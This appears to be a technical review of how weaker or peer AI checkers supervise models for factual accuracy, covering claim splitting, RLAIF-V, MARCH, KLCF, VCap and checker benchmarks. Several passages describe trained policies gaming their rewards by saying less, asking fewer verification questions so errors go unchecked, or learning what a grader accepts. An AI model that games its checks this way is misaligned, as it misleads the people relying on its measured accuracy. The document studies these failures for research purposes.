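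The weaker critic removed 23% of GPT-4's hallucinations according to one judge and 56% according to the other. For ChatGPT's summaries, each judge counted the fewest hallucinations when the same model had also been the critic. A revision removes what the critic flagged, which leaves less for the same model to flag as judge, so some of the improvement is agreement between critic and judge. George and Stuhlmüller also checked about a hundred of GPT-4's verdicts. They agreed whenever it labeled a claim as supported, but with only 66% of the hallucinations it flagged, so they estimate that the true number of hallucinations is about two thirds of the reported number.

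### Errors in the splitting itself

A checker can judge only the claims it receives. In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) looked for cases in which a model judged a whole text correctly but misjudged it after it was split into claims. One example is a passage about the Sukhoi Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft, which ends by saying that the aircraft's success will depend on its combat performance and its ability to meet the Russian military's needs. VeriScore, the tool that Chen and colleagues used in training, extracted claims about delays, budgets and engines but none from the last sentence.

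How often such omissions occur depends on the model that splits the answer. *REFCHECKER* (Hu, Ru and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to grade several extractors. GPT-4 captured 88.6% of the claims in an answer. Mistral, a small open model, captured 68.2%, which rose to 84.8% after it was trained on a larger model's extractions. A missed claim has the same effect as an accepted one. If an extractor misses 32% of true and false claims alike, a checker with t = 0.85 and f = 0.40 behaves like one with t = 0.90 and f = 0.59, and the gap between t and f shrinks from 0.45 to 0.31.

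Extractors seldom misstate what they do extract. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two people examined 410 extracted claims and found one that misrepresented the original answer. There is less agreement on how finely to divide a sentence. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators produced different numbers of claims for 66 of 277 sentences, and ChatGPT produced more in 48 of those. The division affects scores based on counting claims, because one false statement can lead to two rejections if the extractor splits it in two.

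### Claims that lose their context

For the same passage about the Su-57, FActScore's method did keep the last sentence, but one of the resulting claims was "One factor is its performance in combat situations." A checker given only this claim can't determine what "its" refers to or what the factor affects. In the hand check of 410 claims, 13 (3.2%) needed the surrounding text to make sense.

A claim can also lose its date. REFCHECKER reduces each claim to a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Trump, president of, US). Hu, Ru and colleagues point out that this claim was true in 2018 and false in 2022, but the format has no place for the year.

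Several later methods restore some of the context. *DnDScore* (2024) gives the checker each claim together with its context. *TriQua* (2026) instructs the splitter to read the question and the surrounding text before extracting claims. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) tests a second check of each fact in which the checker also sees the full original statement. *CREDENCE* (2026) adds a step to repair faulty splits. But longer prompts bring back some of the difficulty that splitting removed for a weak checker.

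### True claims that mislead together

*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) describes a Llama model's biography of Dick Hanley that says he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia supports both dates, but for different men. The swimmer Dick Hanley was born in 1936, and the Dick Hanley known for American football died in 1970. The biography gets a FActScore of 100% because each claim passes when checked separately, even though the person it describes never existed.

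Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that several people share and corrected the measure to require that one person's page support all the facts a reader would take to be about one person. Human annotators applied both measures to 100 biographies from each of three models. The Llama model's score fell from 94.8% to 78.4%, that of Tulu, another open model, from 91.9% to 83.2%, and ChatGPT's from 98.3% to 92.1%. Llama ranked above Tulu on the original measure but below it on the corrected one, so a checker that judged the claims separately would have favored the model that more often merged different people into one.

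The prompts in this experiment made it easy to mix people up, because the search results could include pages about several people with the same name. The gap is probably smaller for ordinary answers. A false link between true claims can also make an answer wrong. Chiang and Lee give the example of a claim that Tokyo has about 14 million inhabitants because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but one doesn't explain the other. Their corrected measure doesn't test for such links, and they don't estimate how common the links are. George and Stuhlmüller found summaries that wrongly implied a link between two independent findings. Their critic could detect this because it checked whole sentences, which keep words such as "because" and "therefore".

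### Omissions and reasoning across an answer

Checking each claim in an answer doesn't detect what the answer leaves out. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England. It calls her queen, then says that her father's annulment excluded her from the succession and that her half-brother took the throne. It never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. Its precision is high, but a reader would miss the most important event. FActScore doesn't measure such gaps. A reward for the number of supported facts, like the one Chen and colleagues added, fills them only by chance, because any other true fact earns just as much. Precision also counts all errors equally, so a wrong shirt color lowers it as much as a wrong cause of death.

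Some statements require a judgment about several parts at once. *Atomic Visual Entailment* (2026) tests whether models can tell if a picture supports a statement. When models judged the whole statement, accuracy fell from 77.4% for statements with one part to 63.7% for those with four or more. But judging each part independently did worse than every other method on statements with two or more parts. Compounding errors may explain some of this. If a statement passes only when all its parts pass, a checker with t = 0.85 and independent errors accepts a true four-part statement just 52% of the time. RLAIF-V's count is less affected, since one false rejection lowers the score by only one point, but it still can't detect an error in the relation between the parts.

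### Which checkers benefit

Splitting an answer makes each claim easier to check but also introduces errors, so whether it helps depends on the checker. Hu, Long and Wang tested this on Wikipedia claims about a sentence long, using balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 50%. Splitting with FActScore's method raised a weak checker, AlignScore, from 54.8% to 56.9%, but lowered a stronger one, MiniCheck, from 80.0% to 71.1%. The *MiniCheck* paper (2024) also reports no consistent gain from splitting short claims, at two to four times the cost.

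Splitting can help more with longer answers, if the pieces aren't too small. GPT-4o-mini checked ChatGPT's answers to world-knowledge questions with 65.3% accuracy without splitting. VeriScore's method, which produced about five claims per answer, raised this to 67.3%, while FActScore's, which produced almost nine, lowered it to 57.9%. Accuracy rose to 67.0% after a model checked FActScore's claims for mistakes and revised them, so most of the loss came from bad splitting. In REFCHECKER's tests, splitting answers into claims made of a subject, relation and object beat whole-answer checking by about 10 points on a standard accuracy measure, averaged over seven checkers. Checking sentence by sentence gained 5 points, and checking loosely defined phrases gained less.

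No single claim size suits every checker, so some recent methods train the splitter, the model that divides an answer into claims. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) trains it to produce claims of a size that the particular checker handles well. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) also trains the splitter, but the splitter still leaves some compound statements whole, and the checker accepts some of these on partial evidence.

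These results are encouraging for weak supervision because the weaker checkers tended to gain the most. But these checkers were weaker than other checkers, and may not have been weaker than the model whose answers they judged. AlignScore also improved but remained close to guessing.

The evidence supplied with each claim also matters. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) split 399 Twitter rumors into 1,169 smaller claims. Splitting helped substantially when each claim came with the specific sentences relevant to it, but it didn't help, and often did harm, when every claim came with the same full set of articles. RLAIF-V benefits from splitting even though it supplies the same whole image with every question, perhaps because a question about a clock is enough to direct an image model to the clock.

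Akhter and colleagues also found that when the verdicts on the smaller claims were unreliable, a checker that abstained caused much less damage than one that guessed wrong. RLAIF-V has no option to abstain, so a claim with probabilities of 0.46 for "no" and 0.45 for "yes" counts as a full rejection.

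## Training on feedback from a peer model or from the model itself

Splitting answers into claims can make a modest image model usable as a checker. RLAIF-V uses the resulting verdicts in several rounds of training, and in one case the model checks its own answers.

### How RLAIF-V trains a policy

The policy generates all the answers to a prompt, and only the random seed changes between them, so that differences in style don't affect the comparison. Yu and colleagues call this "deconfounding". If the preferred answers came from one model and the rejected answers from another, the policy could lower the DPO loss by learning to copy the first model's phrasing.

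Yu and colleagues tested this on prompts from RLHF-V, a dataset in which people had corrected hallucinations in the answers of several image models. They again trained LLaVA 1.5. When they trained it on the human corrections, 28.5% of its descriptions mentioned an object that wasn't in the picture. When they trained it on its own sampled answers, with LLaVA-NeXT as the checker, 10.1% did. When they then replaced the preferred answers with the more accurate human-written ones, the rate rose to 25.7%, and accuracy on yes-or-no questions about images fell from 80.1% to 73.3%, no better than before training.

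They suspect that the human wording gave the policy superficial patterns to learn. Many of the human corrections may also have fixed mistakes that the policy didn't make. None of the answers in RLHF-V came from this version of LLaVA, and two thirds came from two models whose strengths and weaknesses across question types were quite different.

For the same reason, a fixed set of pairs becomes outdated as the policy stops making some mistakes and starts making others. RLAIF-V therefore runs four rounds. In each round, the current policy answers 4,000 prompts, the checker scores the answers, and DPO trains the policy on the resulting pairs. The checker doesn't change. For the 7B policy, collecting feedback took 48 hours on a machine with eight GPUs, and training took 6 hours.

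The trained policy can also choose among its own answers by using its implicit DPO reward, which is a sum over an answer's tokens (words or parts of words). If each token contributes −0.01 on average, a 50-token answer scores −0.5 and a 100-token answer scores −1.0, so short answers tend to score higher. Yu and colleagues therefore divide the sum by the number of tokens. They used the reward to choose the best of 64 answers from LLaVA 1.5. Without the division, the chosen answers were 7.7 words shorter than an ordinary sample, and with it they were 3.9 words longer.

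### Did the policies surpass their checkers?

In one of the two main runs, LLaVA-NeXT checked the answers of LLaVA 1.5. In the other, the 12-billion-parameter OmniLMM was both the model being trained and the checker. Object HalBench tests whether descriptions mention common objects that aren't in the picture. Human evaluators checked 146 answers for any hallucination. AMBER uses yes-or-no questions about images, and MMStar tests general ability.

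| | LLaVA 1.5 before | After | Its checker, LLaVA-NeXT | OmniLMM before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, answers with a hallucination | 54.5% | 10.5% | 12.6% | 19.4% | 4.5% |
| Human evaluation, answers with a hallucination | 67.1% | 44.5% | 53.4% | 52.7% | 35.6% |
| AMBER, correct | 73.5% | 76.8% | 81.4% | 86.5% | 88.0% |
| MMStar score | 33.3 | 35.4 | 51.6 | 39.7 | 40.9 |

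After training, both policies hallucinated less than their checkers did when writing answers themselves. For LLaVA 1.5 the margin was small, at 13 of 146 answers in the human evaluation, and could be due to chance. Its improvement over the untrained policy was much larger, at 33 answers. Choosing the best of several answers further lowered the hallucination rate in the human evaluation, to 39.7% for LLaVA 1.5 and 29.5% for OmniLMM.

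Comparing the accuracy of the policy's statements with that of the checker's verdicts is harder, because Yu and colleagues didn't measure how often the verdicts on individual claims were right. A rough substitute is the checker's accuracy on AMBER, where LLaVA-NeXT answered 81.4% of questions correctly. Of the objects that the policy, LLaVA 1.5, mentioned on Object HalBench, 72.2% were in the picture before training and 94.8% afterward. The policy's accuracy therefore rose from below its checker's to above it, although the two benchmarks test different things. On AMBER, LLaVA 1.5 remained a worse judge than LLaVA-NeXT.

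The third yardstick, performance after training on correct labels, isn't available for either run. The human corrections in RLHF-V come closest, but most were made to other models' answers.

Neither run tests a checker that starts out weaker than the policy. When training began, the checker LLaVA-NeXT was better than the policy LLaVA 1.5 on all four measures. OmniLMM started level with its checker and became the better writer during training because the checker stayed fixed. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) also objects that this kind of peer feedback still requires additional models. Even in the OmniLMM run, a separate text model split the answers.

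The earlier test with a smaller checker doesn't fill the gap either, because that checker, OmniLMM, was still well ahead of LLaVA 1.5, the policy it was checking. LLaVA 1.5 improved less with feedback from OmniLMM than from LLaVA-NeXT, reaching 75.2% on AMBER instead of 80.5%. Yet OmniLMM was better than LLaVA-NeXT at AMBER's questions, so neither size nor a general test of yes-or-no accuracy is enough to compare checkers. OmniLMM's feedback may have been weaker because it tends to fail where LLaVA 1.5 does. On another benchmark, the two models' scores across eight types of question correlated at 0.81.

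### Why writing improved more than recognition

OmniLMM's rate of object hallucinations fell by about three quarters, while its AMBER accuracy rose by only 1.5 percentage points. We would expect this if the model could already recognize many of its own mistakes. For example, a model describing a dinner table might mention a fork because such descriptions usually do, but it may correctly answer no when asked directly whether the picture shows one.

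Suppose a model writes 100 claims, 20 of them false, and when asked to check them, it recognizes 14 of the false ones and rejects no true ones. Training on those verdicts could remove the 14, raising the share of true claims from 80% to 93% (80 of 86). The model would be no better at answering questions, and it would still make the six false claims it can't recognize.

Object hallucinations are a favorable case because it is easy to check whether an object, such as a fork, is present. After training, only 4.5% of OmniLMM's descriptions on Object HalBench contained a nonexistent object, but human evaluators still found some hallucination in 35.6% of the answers they checked. Most of the remaining errors are probably of other kinds, such as wrong counts, attributes or relations.

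The feedback also transferred to other models. Yu and colleagues used the pairs from OmniLMM's first round to train four other image models, including LLaVA 1.5. All four hallucinated less, and some improved more than OmniLMM did. Pairs from the policy itself may be the best choice, but pairs from a model that makes similar mistakes can evidently work.

### Did they hallucinate less by saying less?

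Yu and colleagues balanced answer lengths because counting rejected claims favors short answers. But answers of equal length can contain different amounts of information. For example, "A man is holding a small object" is as long as "A man is holding a red cup" but much less likely to be wrong.

Several results suggest that the policies didn't just say less. For LLaVA 1.5, the share of mentioned objects that weren't in the picture fell by 81%, about as much as the share of descriptions that mentioned any such object. If the policy had mentioned fewer objects without becoming more selective, the first share would have stayed the same. Saying less can't raise AMBER accuracy either, because every question requires a yes or a no. GPT-4, using detailed picture descriptions that people had checked and extended, also judged the trained policies more helpful overall than the untrained ones.

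None of this rules out selective omission. A policy that stops mentioning small or partly hidden objects would hallucinate less, but it would also leave out some objects that are there. Counting the real objects in the descriptions before and after training would measure this, but Yu and colleagues' results don't include such a count. GPT-4's comparisons show that truthfulness and usefulness can differ. On 261 instructions, it rated the trained OmniLMM more trustworthy than GPT-4V 54.8% of the time, but better overall only 25.9% of the time.

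### MARCH: one model in three roles

A checker can compare claims with a document, just as it can with a picture. In *MARCH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer questions from retrieved documents and to check its own answers. The same model plays three roles, each with its own prompt.

As the Solver, the model reads the documents and answers the question. As the Proposer, it turns each important number in the answer into a question. For example, one answer about a form of parkinsonism found in Guadeloupe included the claim that 78% of patients had a certain sleep disorder, so the Proposer asked what percentage had it. As the Checker, the model answers each of these questions from the documents several times, without seeing the Solver's answer, and its most common reply is used. The reward is 0 if all the Checker's numbers match the Solver's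 and −1 if any differ.

Hiding the answer matters because a checker that sees a plausible statement may be biased toward accepting it. RLAIF-V's checker doesn't see the whole answer, but a question such as "Does the clock read around 11:20?" still contains the claim. MARCH's Checker isn't shown the claimed number and has to find it independently.

The method uses outside evidence from a search, but no correct answers or stronger model during training. On FACTS Grounding, which tests whether answers follow from a long document, the share of fully supported answers rose from 57.1% to 85.2% after training on 4,721 biomedical questions. Training on 9,000 general questions raised it to 80.1%. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, graded the results. When Qwen3-8B was the model being trained, the score rose less, from 52.4% to about 64%.

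These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because Li, Zhang and colleagues saved the model every 20 updates and reported the version with the highest average score on the test benchmarks. Llama's starting score on one task is also 48.7% in one of their tables but 28.7% in another.

Unlike RLAIF-V, MARCH also trains the checker. It rewards both the Solver's answer and the Checker's reading, and the model became better at judging answers as well as writing them. On a benchmark for choosing the better of two answers to a question about a document, its accuracy rose from 29.7% to 52.3%. However, training the Checker didn't always improve grounding. Compared with training the Solver alone, training both raised the FACTS Grounding score from 77.1% to 81.5% with the biomedical questions but lowered it from 80.1% to 76.6% with the general ones.

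Agreement between the two roles is also an imperfect sign that an answer is correct. If the model misreads a table in the same way as Solver and as Checker, the answer earns the full reward. Separate prompts keep the answer from influencing the Checker, but both roles still have the same abilities.

The reward also encourages the model to say less. If each number has an independent 95% chance of matching, an answer with five numbers passes 77% of the time and one with fifteen passes 46% of the time. The Proposer did ask fewer questions as training went on, and the decline was faster when the Checker was also being trained. Answers may have contained fewer numbers, or the Proposer may have skipped some, which would let errors pass unchecked. Instructing the Proposer to ask at least three questions largely stopped the decline. Even then, MARCH checks only numbers, so a wrong name or a false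 causal claim doesn't affect the reward.

### KLCF: checking facts from memory

Biographies and other long answers from memory are harder to check because the checker has no document to consult. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on such answers. Its method, KLCF, is meant to make a model state more of the facts it has already learned and fewer claims that go beyond them.

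Before training, the original model answers each question eight times. A separate model extracts the claims, and Qwen2.5-72B compares each one with Wikipedia. Claims that pass go into a checklist for that question. After duplicates and minor facts are removed, each checklist has about 11 items on average. The verdicts are also used to train a checker, the same size as the policy, to judge claims without looking anything up.

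The policy then trains with GRPO. Its reward combines the peer checker's average score for all the answer's claims, the share of checklist items the answer covers, and the share of covered items it gets right, weighted 2:1:1. Further terms reward readability and penalize incorrect formatting and excessive length. This stage requires no searches, so computing rewards takes about two minutes per update, compared with almost 18 for a reward based on FActScore.

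Li, Wang and colleagues tried several combinations of rewards on the 14B model. The table shows results on LongWiki, a set of questions about Wikipedia topics. The last column gives the number of supported facts in an answer as a percentage of a 32-fact target, capped at 100%.

| Reward | Claims that are supported | Supported facts, share of target |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 43.5% | 66.1% |
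| Model's own estimate that its claims are true | 56.7% | 49.8% |
| Peer checker only | 72.4% | 36.9% |
| Checklist only | 42.4% | 67.8% |
| Full KLCF | 55.2% | 68.1% |

Training on the peer checker's score alone made the policy much more accurate, but it stated far fewer true facts. The checklist alone had little effect on accuracy. Using both raised accuracy by almost 12 percentage points without reducing the number of true facts. The result was similar for the 7B and 32B models. In this experiment, at least, the peer checker discouraged false claims but needed something else to keep the answers informative.

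The second row is the closest to pure self-supervision, and the model's answers there sometimes lost much of their detail. On LongFact, another set of questions, the model's supported facts fell from 61.4% to 23.2% of the target, while accuracy rose only from 68.5% to 71.8%.

KLCF avoids searches during reinforcement learning, but its checklist contains only facts that a model five times the policy's size had already confirmed with Wikipedia. The peer checker was also trained on the larger model's verdicts, but gained only a little from them. The original 14B model, given a few examples, judged 81.0% of claims correctly on a balanced test, and training raised this to 83.5%, so most of the checker's ability was already present in a model of the policy's size.

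Qwen2.5-72B and Wikipedia were also used to grade the final answers, so some of the measured improvement may come from the model learning which claims that combination accepts. GPT-4.1, which had no part in producing the verdicts, preferred KLCF's answers to the original model's 94.6% of the time on LongFact. But it was instructed to judge comprehensiveness as well as accuracy, and KLCF's answers contained more facts.

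A model can also check its own answers and decline to answer when it is unsure. *Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) trains models to give a first answer, ask themselves a probing question, judge whether the two replies are consistent, and then answer or abstain. Across several models, this reduced hallucinations by 9.7 to 53.3%, while recall fell by 0.4 to 5.7%. Self-checking therefore doesn't always lose as much detail as it did on LongFact.

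### Newer policies and weaker supervision

There doesn't seem to be a clear replication of RLAIF-V with a newer policy and a strictly weaker checker. *MiniCPM-V 4.5* (2025) uses the RLAIF-V procedure as a stage in training a newer image model and extends it to video. This shows that developers still find the procedure useful, but leaves the question about weaker checkers open. Pang and colleagues use a 9-billion-parameter judge, but they give it a human-reviewed reference answer. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) has a more suitable design because it trains policies with different checkers and grades them with separate, more trusted ones. It argues that training tolerates erroneous rewards, but acknowledges that the two kinds of checkers may share biases.

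The most informative recent experiment with images is *VCap* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen3-VL-8B to describe pictures. A reward model compares the policy's caption with a reference caption from another model to find omissions and contradictions, then checks the picture to decide which caption is right. The "weak" in the paper's subtitle refers to the reference caption, which may contain errors and omissions. The reward model isn't necessarily weaker than the policy.

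Lu and colleagues use a simple probability model to explain why an incomplete reference can suffice. Suppose a picture contains 50 facts, the reference mentions 20 of them, and the policy gets two facts wrong at random. The probability that both errors fall outside the reference is (30/50) × (29/49), or about 36%. If the reference mentions only 10 facts, the probability rises to about 64%. The shorter reference catches fewer errors, but a caption without errors still does best, so weaker supervision slows learning without changing its direction, as is also the case when the checker makes random errors.

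The argument assumes that the reference mentions a random selection of facts, but real captions tend to mention the same prominent things and omit the same minor ones. If the references never describe the lettering on signs, the policy can get the lettering wrong without penalty, however long it trains.

The method worked well. In the first round, the references came from an existing captioning model. In the second, the model trained in the first round wrote new references, and Lu and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. On one benchmark, the factual accuracy score rose from 76.3 to 81.5 after the first round and 86.4 after the second, while the coverage score rose from 71.3 to 74.0 and then 74.2. On another benchmark, precision rose from 82.7 to 87.8 in the first round but fell to 86.4 in the second, so the evidence is mixed on whether a model can keep improving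 by training on its own references.

The policy's captions averaged 1,511 words, about four times the length of GPT-5.4's, so it didn't achieve this by saying less. Over 500 pictures, people confirmed 494 errors in its captions and 996 in GPT-5.4's. They checked only errors that a model had proposed after comparing the captions with one another, so they may have missed mistakes about details that only one caption mentioned. The reward matched people's ranking of two captions only 61.1% of the time, yet training on it produced large gains.

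The reference caption, which gave the reward model a second description to compare with, contributed more to those gains than the picture did. When the reward model had only the picture, the factual accuracy score on the first benchmark ended at 76.3, the same as without training, although precision on the second still rose from 82.7 to 85.8. When it had only the reference caption, the two scores reached 81.4 and 86.9, almost as high as with both. In the first round, the policy may therefore have acquired some of the other captioning model's knowledge, as policies do when they learn from a stronger labeler.

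## Giving a weaker checker source documents or a critic

In the VCap experiment, a second description of a picture helped the reward model more than the picture did. Comparing two texts is often easier than interpreting an image or recalling a fact. A small model that has learned nothing about an explorer can reject a false birth year if it is given a passage with the correct one. A passage can also expose a misconception that the policy and the checker share.

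Even the most capable models add statements that their source doesn't support. Vectara, a company that sells hallucination detection, runs a leaderboard that asks models to summarize more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, using only the information in each article. Vectara's own detection model, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. When the current version of the leaderboard launched, the newly released Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 13.6%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4 were all above 10%, while the much smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%.

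Newer models haven't clearly improved. Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report in *GauntletScore* that on October 22, 2026, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. Gemini 4 Argon's rate was 12.1%, compared with 7.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Cheng and colleagues' scores for answers grounded in a document showed the same pattern.

These rates depend on HHEM's errors. If it wrongly flagged 5% of faithful summaries, a perfect model would have a measured hallucination rate of 5%. The rates also give the share of summaries that contain an error, not the share of claims that are wrong. If each summary contains 20 claims and one summary in ten has a single error, one claim in 200 is wrong.

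### Small checkers beside frontier models

According to Hobbs and Hinson, MiniCheck showed in 2024 that a small model trained on synthetic examples of supported and unsupported claims could match GPT-4 at checking a claim against a document. In 2026 several companies released "decision models", which answer a closed question with a probability instead of generating text. These models now hold the top five places on the leaderboard of LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of 29,320 claims, each with a document and a human label.

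The benchmark scores checkers by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. This equals (1 + t − f) / 2, so it measures the same gap, t − f, that determines the speed of learning in Rad and colleagues' formula. Nimble-v4, a decision model with 9 billion parameters, scores 77.8%, and a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family scores 79.5%.

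GauntletScore, which Hobbs and Hinson's company sells, combines two decision models with a general-purpose frontier model. The decision models read every claim. If both confidently find a claim supported, the system doesn't consult the frontier model. This happened for 20% of the claims, and 98.7% of those verdicts were right. The frontier model also reads the remaining claims. A fixed formula combines the models' answers, starting from even odds and limiting how far any one answer can move the result. Evidence against a claim counts only if two of the models agree. The system scored 79.5%, level with the best single model.

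Hobbs and Hinson also tested each model alone on a sample of 2,992 claims. The last column of the table applies the measured rates to a policy with 80% of its claims supported.

| Checker | Supported claims accepted (t) | Unsupported claims accepted (f) | Balanced accuracy | Supported share after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model A | 89.5% | 32.2% | 78.7% | 91.7% |
| Decision model B | 89.0% | 33.4% | 77.8% | 91.4% |
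| Frontier model | 79.7% | 20.5% | 79.6% | 94.0% |
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 22.5% | 80.0% | 93.6% |

The frontier model beats the decision models by only one or two points of balanced accuracy. It is stricter, so it accepts fewer unsupported claims but wrongly rejects about twice as many supported ones. Hobbs and Hinson tested each model with only one prompt, and a different prompt might change the ranking. The decision models' own results are better evidence for weak supervision than GauntletScore's, because GauntletScore used the frontier model on four out of five claims.

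Capability seems to matter more when the document is long. Decision model A's balanced accuracy fell from 80.2% on documents under 200 words to 74.7% on those of 800 words or more, although the mix of datasets also changed. On full news articles with multi-sentence summaries, the model caught 21 of 57 unsupported summaries. GauntletScore caught 33, in several cases because it checked the summary one sentence at a time. On a sample of these articles, the frontier model alone did almost as well as GauntletScore.

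A checker with these rates gives a very reliable writer little useful feedback. If one 20-claim summary is fully supported and another has a single unsupported claim, a checker with t = 0.89, f = 0.33 and independent errors rejects an average of 2.2 claims in the first and 2.8 in the second. Excluding ties, it ranks the better summary higher 64% of the time. If only one summary in ten contains an error, both summaries are faithful in about four pairs out of five, and the checker's ranking of those pairs depends only on its false rejections.

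### Making the claims explicit first

Some texts are hard to check because their claims are implicit. In *PremiseCheck*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied reviewers' comments on scientific papers. One reviewer complained that a technique was hard to reproduce because it had been tested only on Gopher, which isn't public. But the paper's appendix contains results for OPT-6B, whose weights are public. To catch this mistake, a checker has to work out what the comment implies about the paper and then find the relevant passage.

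PremiseCheck gives these two jobs to different models. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, rewrites the comment as up to six explicit premises without seeing the paper. Jev, a cheap decision model, then judges whether each premise is true according to the paper. For premises about general knowledge, such as whether a method is a standard baseline, Jev instead judges whether they are true. The comment gets the score of its lowest-scoring premise.

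Song and colleagues tested the system on 9,267 comments about 217 papers. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen false comment gets a lower score than a randomly chosen correct one (50% for guessing).

| Checker | Language processing | Machine learning | Natural science | Cost, language processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 reads the paper | 63.2% | 66.9% | 67.8% | 100% |
| Jev alone | 49.9% | 61.2% | 58.7% | 2% |
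| PremiseCheck | 63.0% | 68.7% | 67.5% | 51% |
| PremiseCheck, GPT-5.5 without reasoning | 63.1% | 63.7% | 66.0% | 25% |

On the language-processing papers, Jev was no better than chance with whole comments but matched GPT-5.5 once it had explicit premises. This suggests that it could read the papers well enough but had trouble interpreting the comments. Neither system does well, though. At 63%, more than a third of the comparisons between a false comment and a correct one come out wrong. Expert reviewers made these mistakes, so they are probably harder to catch than most.

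The weaker model still depends on a much stronger one to write the premises. In training, the policy could write them itself, since this step doesn't require access to the source. But it could then leave out the doubtful ones, much as MARCH's Proposer asked fewer questions as training went on.

### A text model that checks picture descriptions

A checker with a good enough reference doesn't need to see the picture. In *Where Do Long Captions Fail?*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-4B to write long descriptions of pictures, using the text-only model Qwen3-8B as the checker. Another model first split a detailed human caption of each picture into claims. The checker then decided whether Qwen3-VL-4B's description supported each claim, contradicted it or didn't mention it.

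To test the checker, the researchers labeled 347 such judgments themselves. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Qwen3-8B reached a kappa of 0.89 with the human labels, compared with 0.94 between the human annotators. If the three labels were equally common, these kappas would correspond to about 93% and 96% raw agreement. The much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 0.92, so the small model was already close to the limit.

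The policy improved as well. In the last quarter of its captions, the share of sentences that contradicted the reference fell from 29.8% to 23.5%, and the share that matched it rose from 29.0% to 43.6%. Most of the rest matched nothing in the reference. Some of these were remarks about a calm atmosphere, which are too vague to contradict it. Hu, Yang and colleagues penalized vague endings separately from factual errors. When they used a simpler reward that gave later sentences more weight, vague sentences became rarer but contradictions rose to 29.1%.

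The checker can't see the images, so everything it knew about a picture came from the human caption. The kappa of 0.89 therefore measures how well it compares texts, and the reward can't detect errors about anything the caption leaves out. The method also needs a detailed human caption for every training picture, so it reduces the need for a capable checker by adding human work.

### Errors with the right evidence in hand

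A checker can have the right evidence in its prompt and still reach the wrong verdict. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba et al., 2026) traced the evidence for 293 claims from the document store to the verdict. The claims came from FEVER and FEVER 2.0, which are based on Wikipedia, and from AVeriTeC, which contains real-world claims. The checker, a Qwen 3.5 model with 9 billion parameters, could answer "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". For AVeriTeC, it could also answer "conflicting evidence".

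The first tests used small stores that held only the evidence human annotators had selected. One search returned complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The checker still got 56 of them wrong.

The model's most common mistake was abstaining when the evidence settled the claim, which it did 33 times. In 18 of these cases, the model had reached a verdict and automatic safeguards overturned it. For example, one claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honoring workers' contributions. In its written reasoning, the model correctly concluded that the passage refuted this, but it entered "supported" as its verdict. A rule that detects such mismatches changed the verdict to "not enough information". Another rule, meant for claims about what someone said, blocked a correct verdict on "35% of revenue goes to states" because it classified "states" as a verb.

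In the other 15 cases the model abstained, often because it required a more explicit statement than the annotators did. For instance, it didn't divide one number by another to check a percentage. It also didn't accept a description of *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as science fiction as evidence that the film isn't horror, a decision that is easy to defend. GauntletScore made similar errors on claims from Wikipedia, rejecting fair paraphrases. A policy trained on such verdicts could learn to copy the wording of its sources and avoid even sound inferences.

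Pavlíček and colleagues then gave ten models the same evidence. The table shows the share of correct verdicts after the safeguards. The last column shows how many of the 215 claims labeled supported or refuted ended as "not enough information".

| Checker | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 9B | 80.0% | 74.2% | 72.0% | 17 |
| Qwen 3.8, 27B | 83.0% | 78.5% | 68.0% | 37 |
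| Qwen 3.5, 122B | 84.0% | 74.2% | 66.0% | 28 |
| Seven others, 14B to 32B | 72.0–85.0% | 60.2–79.6% | 48.0–64.0% | 40–82 |

Larger models weren't consistently better. The 122B model did best of the three Qwen models on FEVER and worst on AVeriTeC, where its 66.0% equals the score for always answering "refuted". But the comparison may favor the 9B model, because Pavlíček and colleagues had used the same claims while developing their system, apparently with that model as the checker. They also didn't check whether the shared evidence was sufficient for each claim, so some abstentions may have been right.

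The checker's errors are also mostly systematic rather than random, even when it has a source document. When the researchers ran the original 9B checker again on the same requests, only 11 of its 293 verdicts changed between correct and incorrect. It had made 78 errors the first time, counting incomplete replies, so at least 67 of them recurred.

### When the evidence is missing

In most training, nobody has selected the relevant passages in advance. Chen and colleagues, for example, checked claims with web search. Pavlíček and colleagues simulated this setting by replacing the small stores with all 20.8 million passages of a Wikipedia snapshot and, for AVeriTeC, with large collections of archived web pages. The 9B checker's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 62.0% on FEVER, from 74.2% to 57.0% on FEVER 2.0 and from 65.0% to 36.0% on AVeriTeC.

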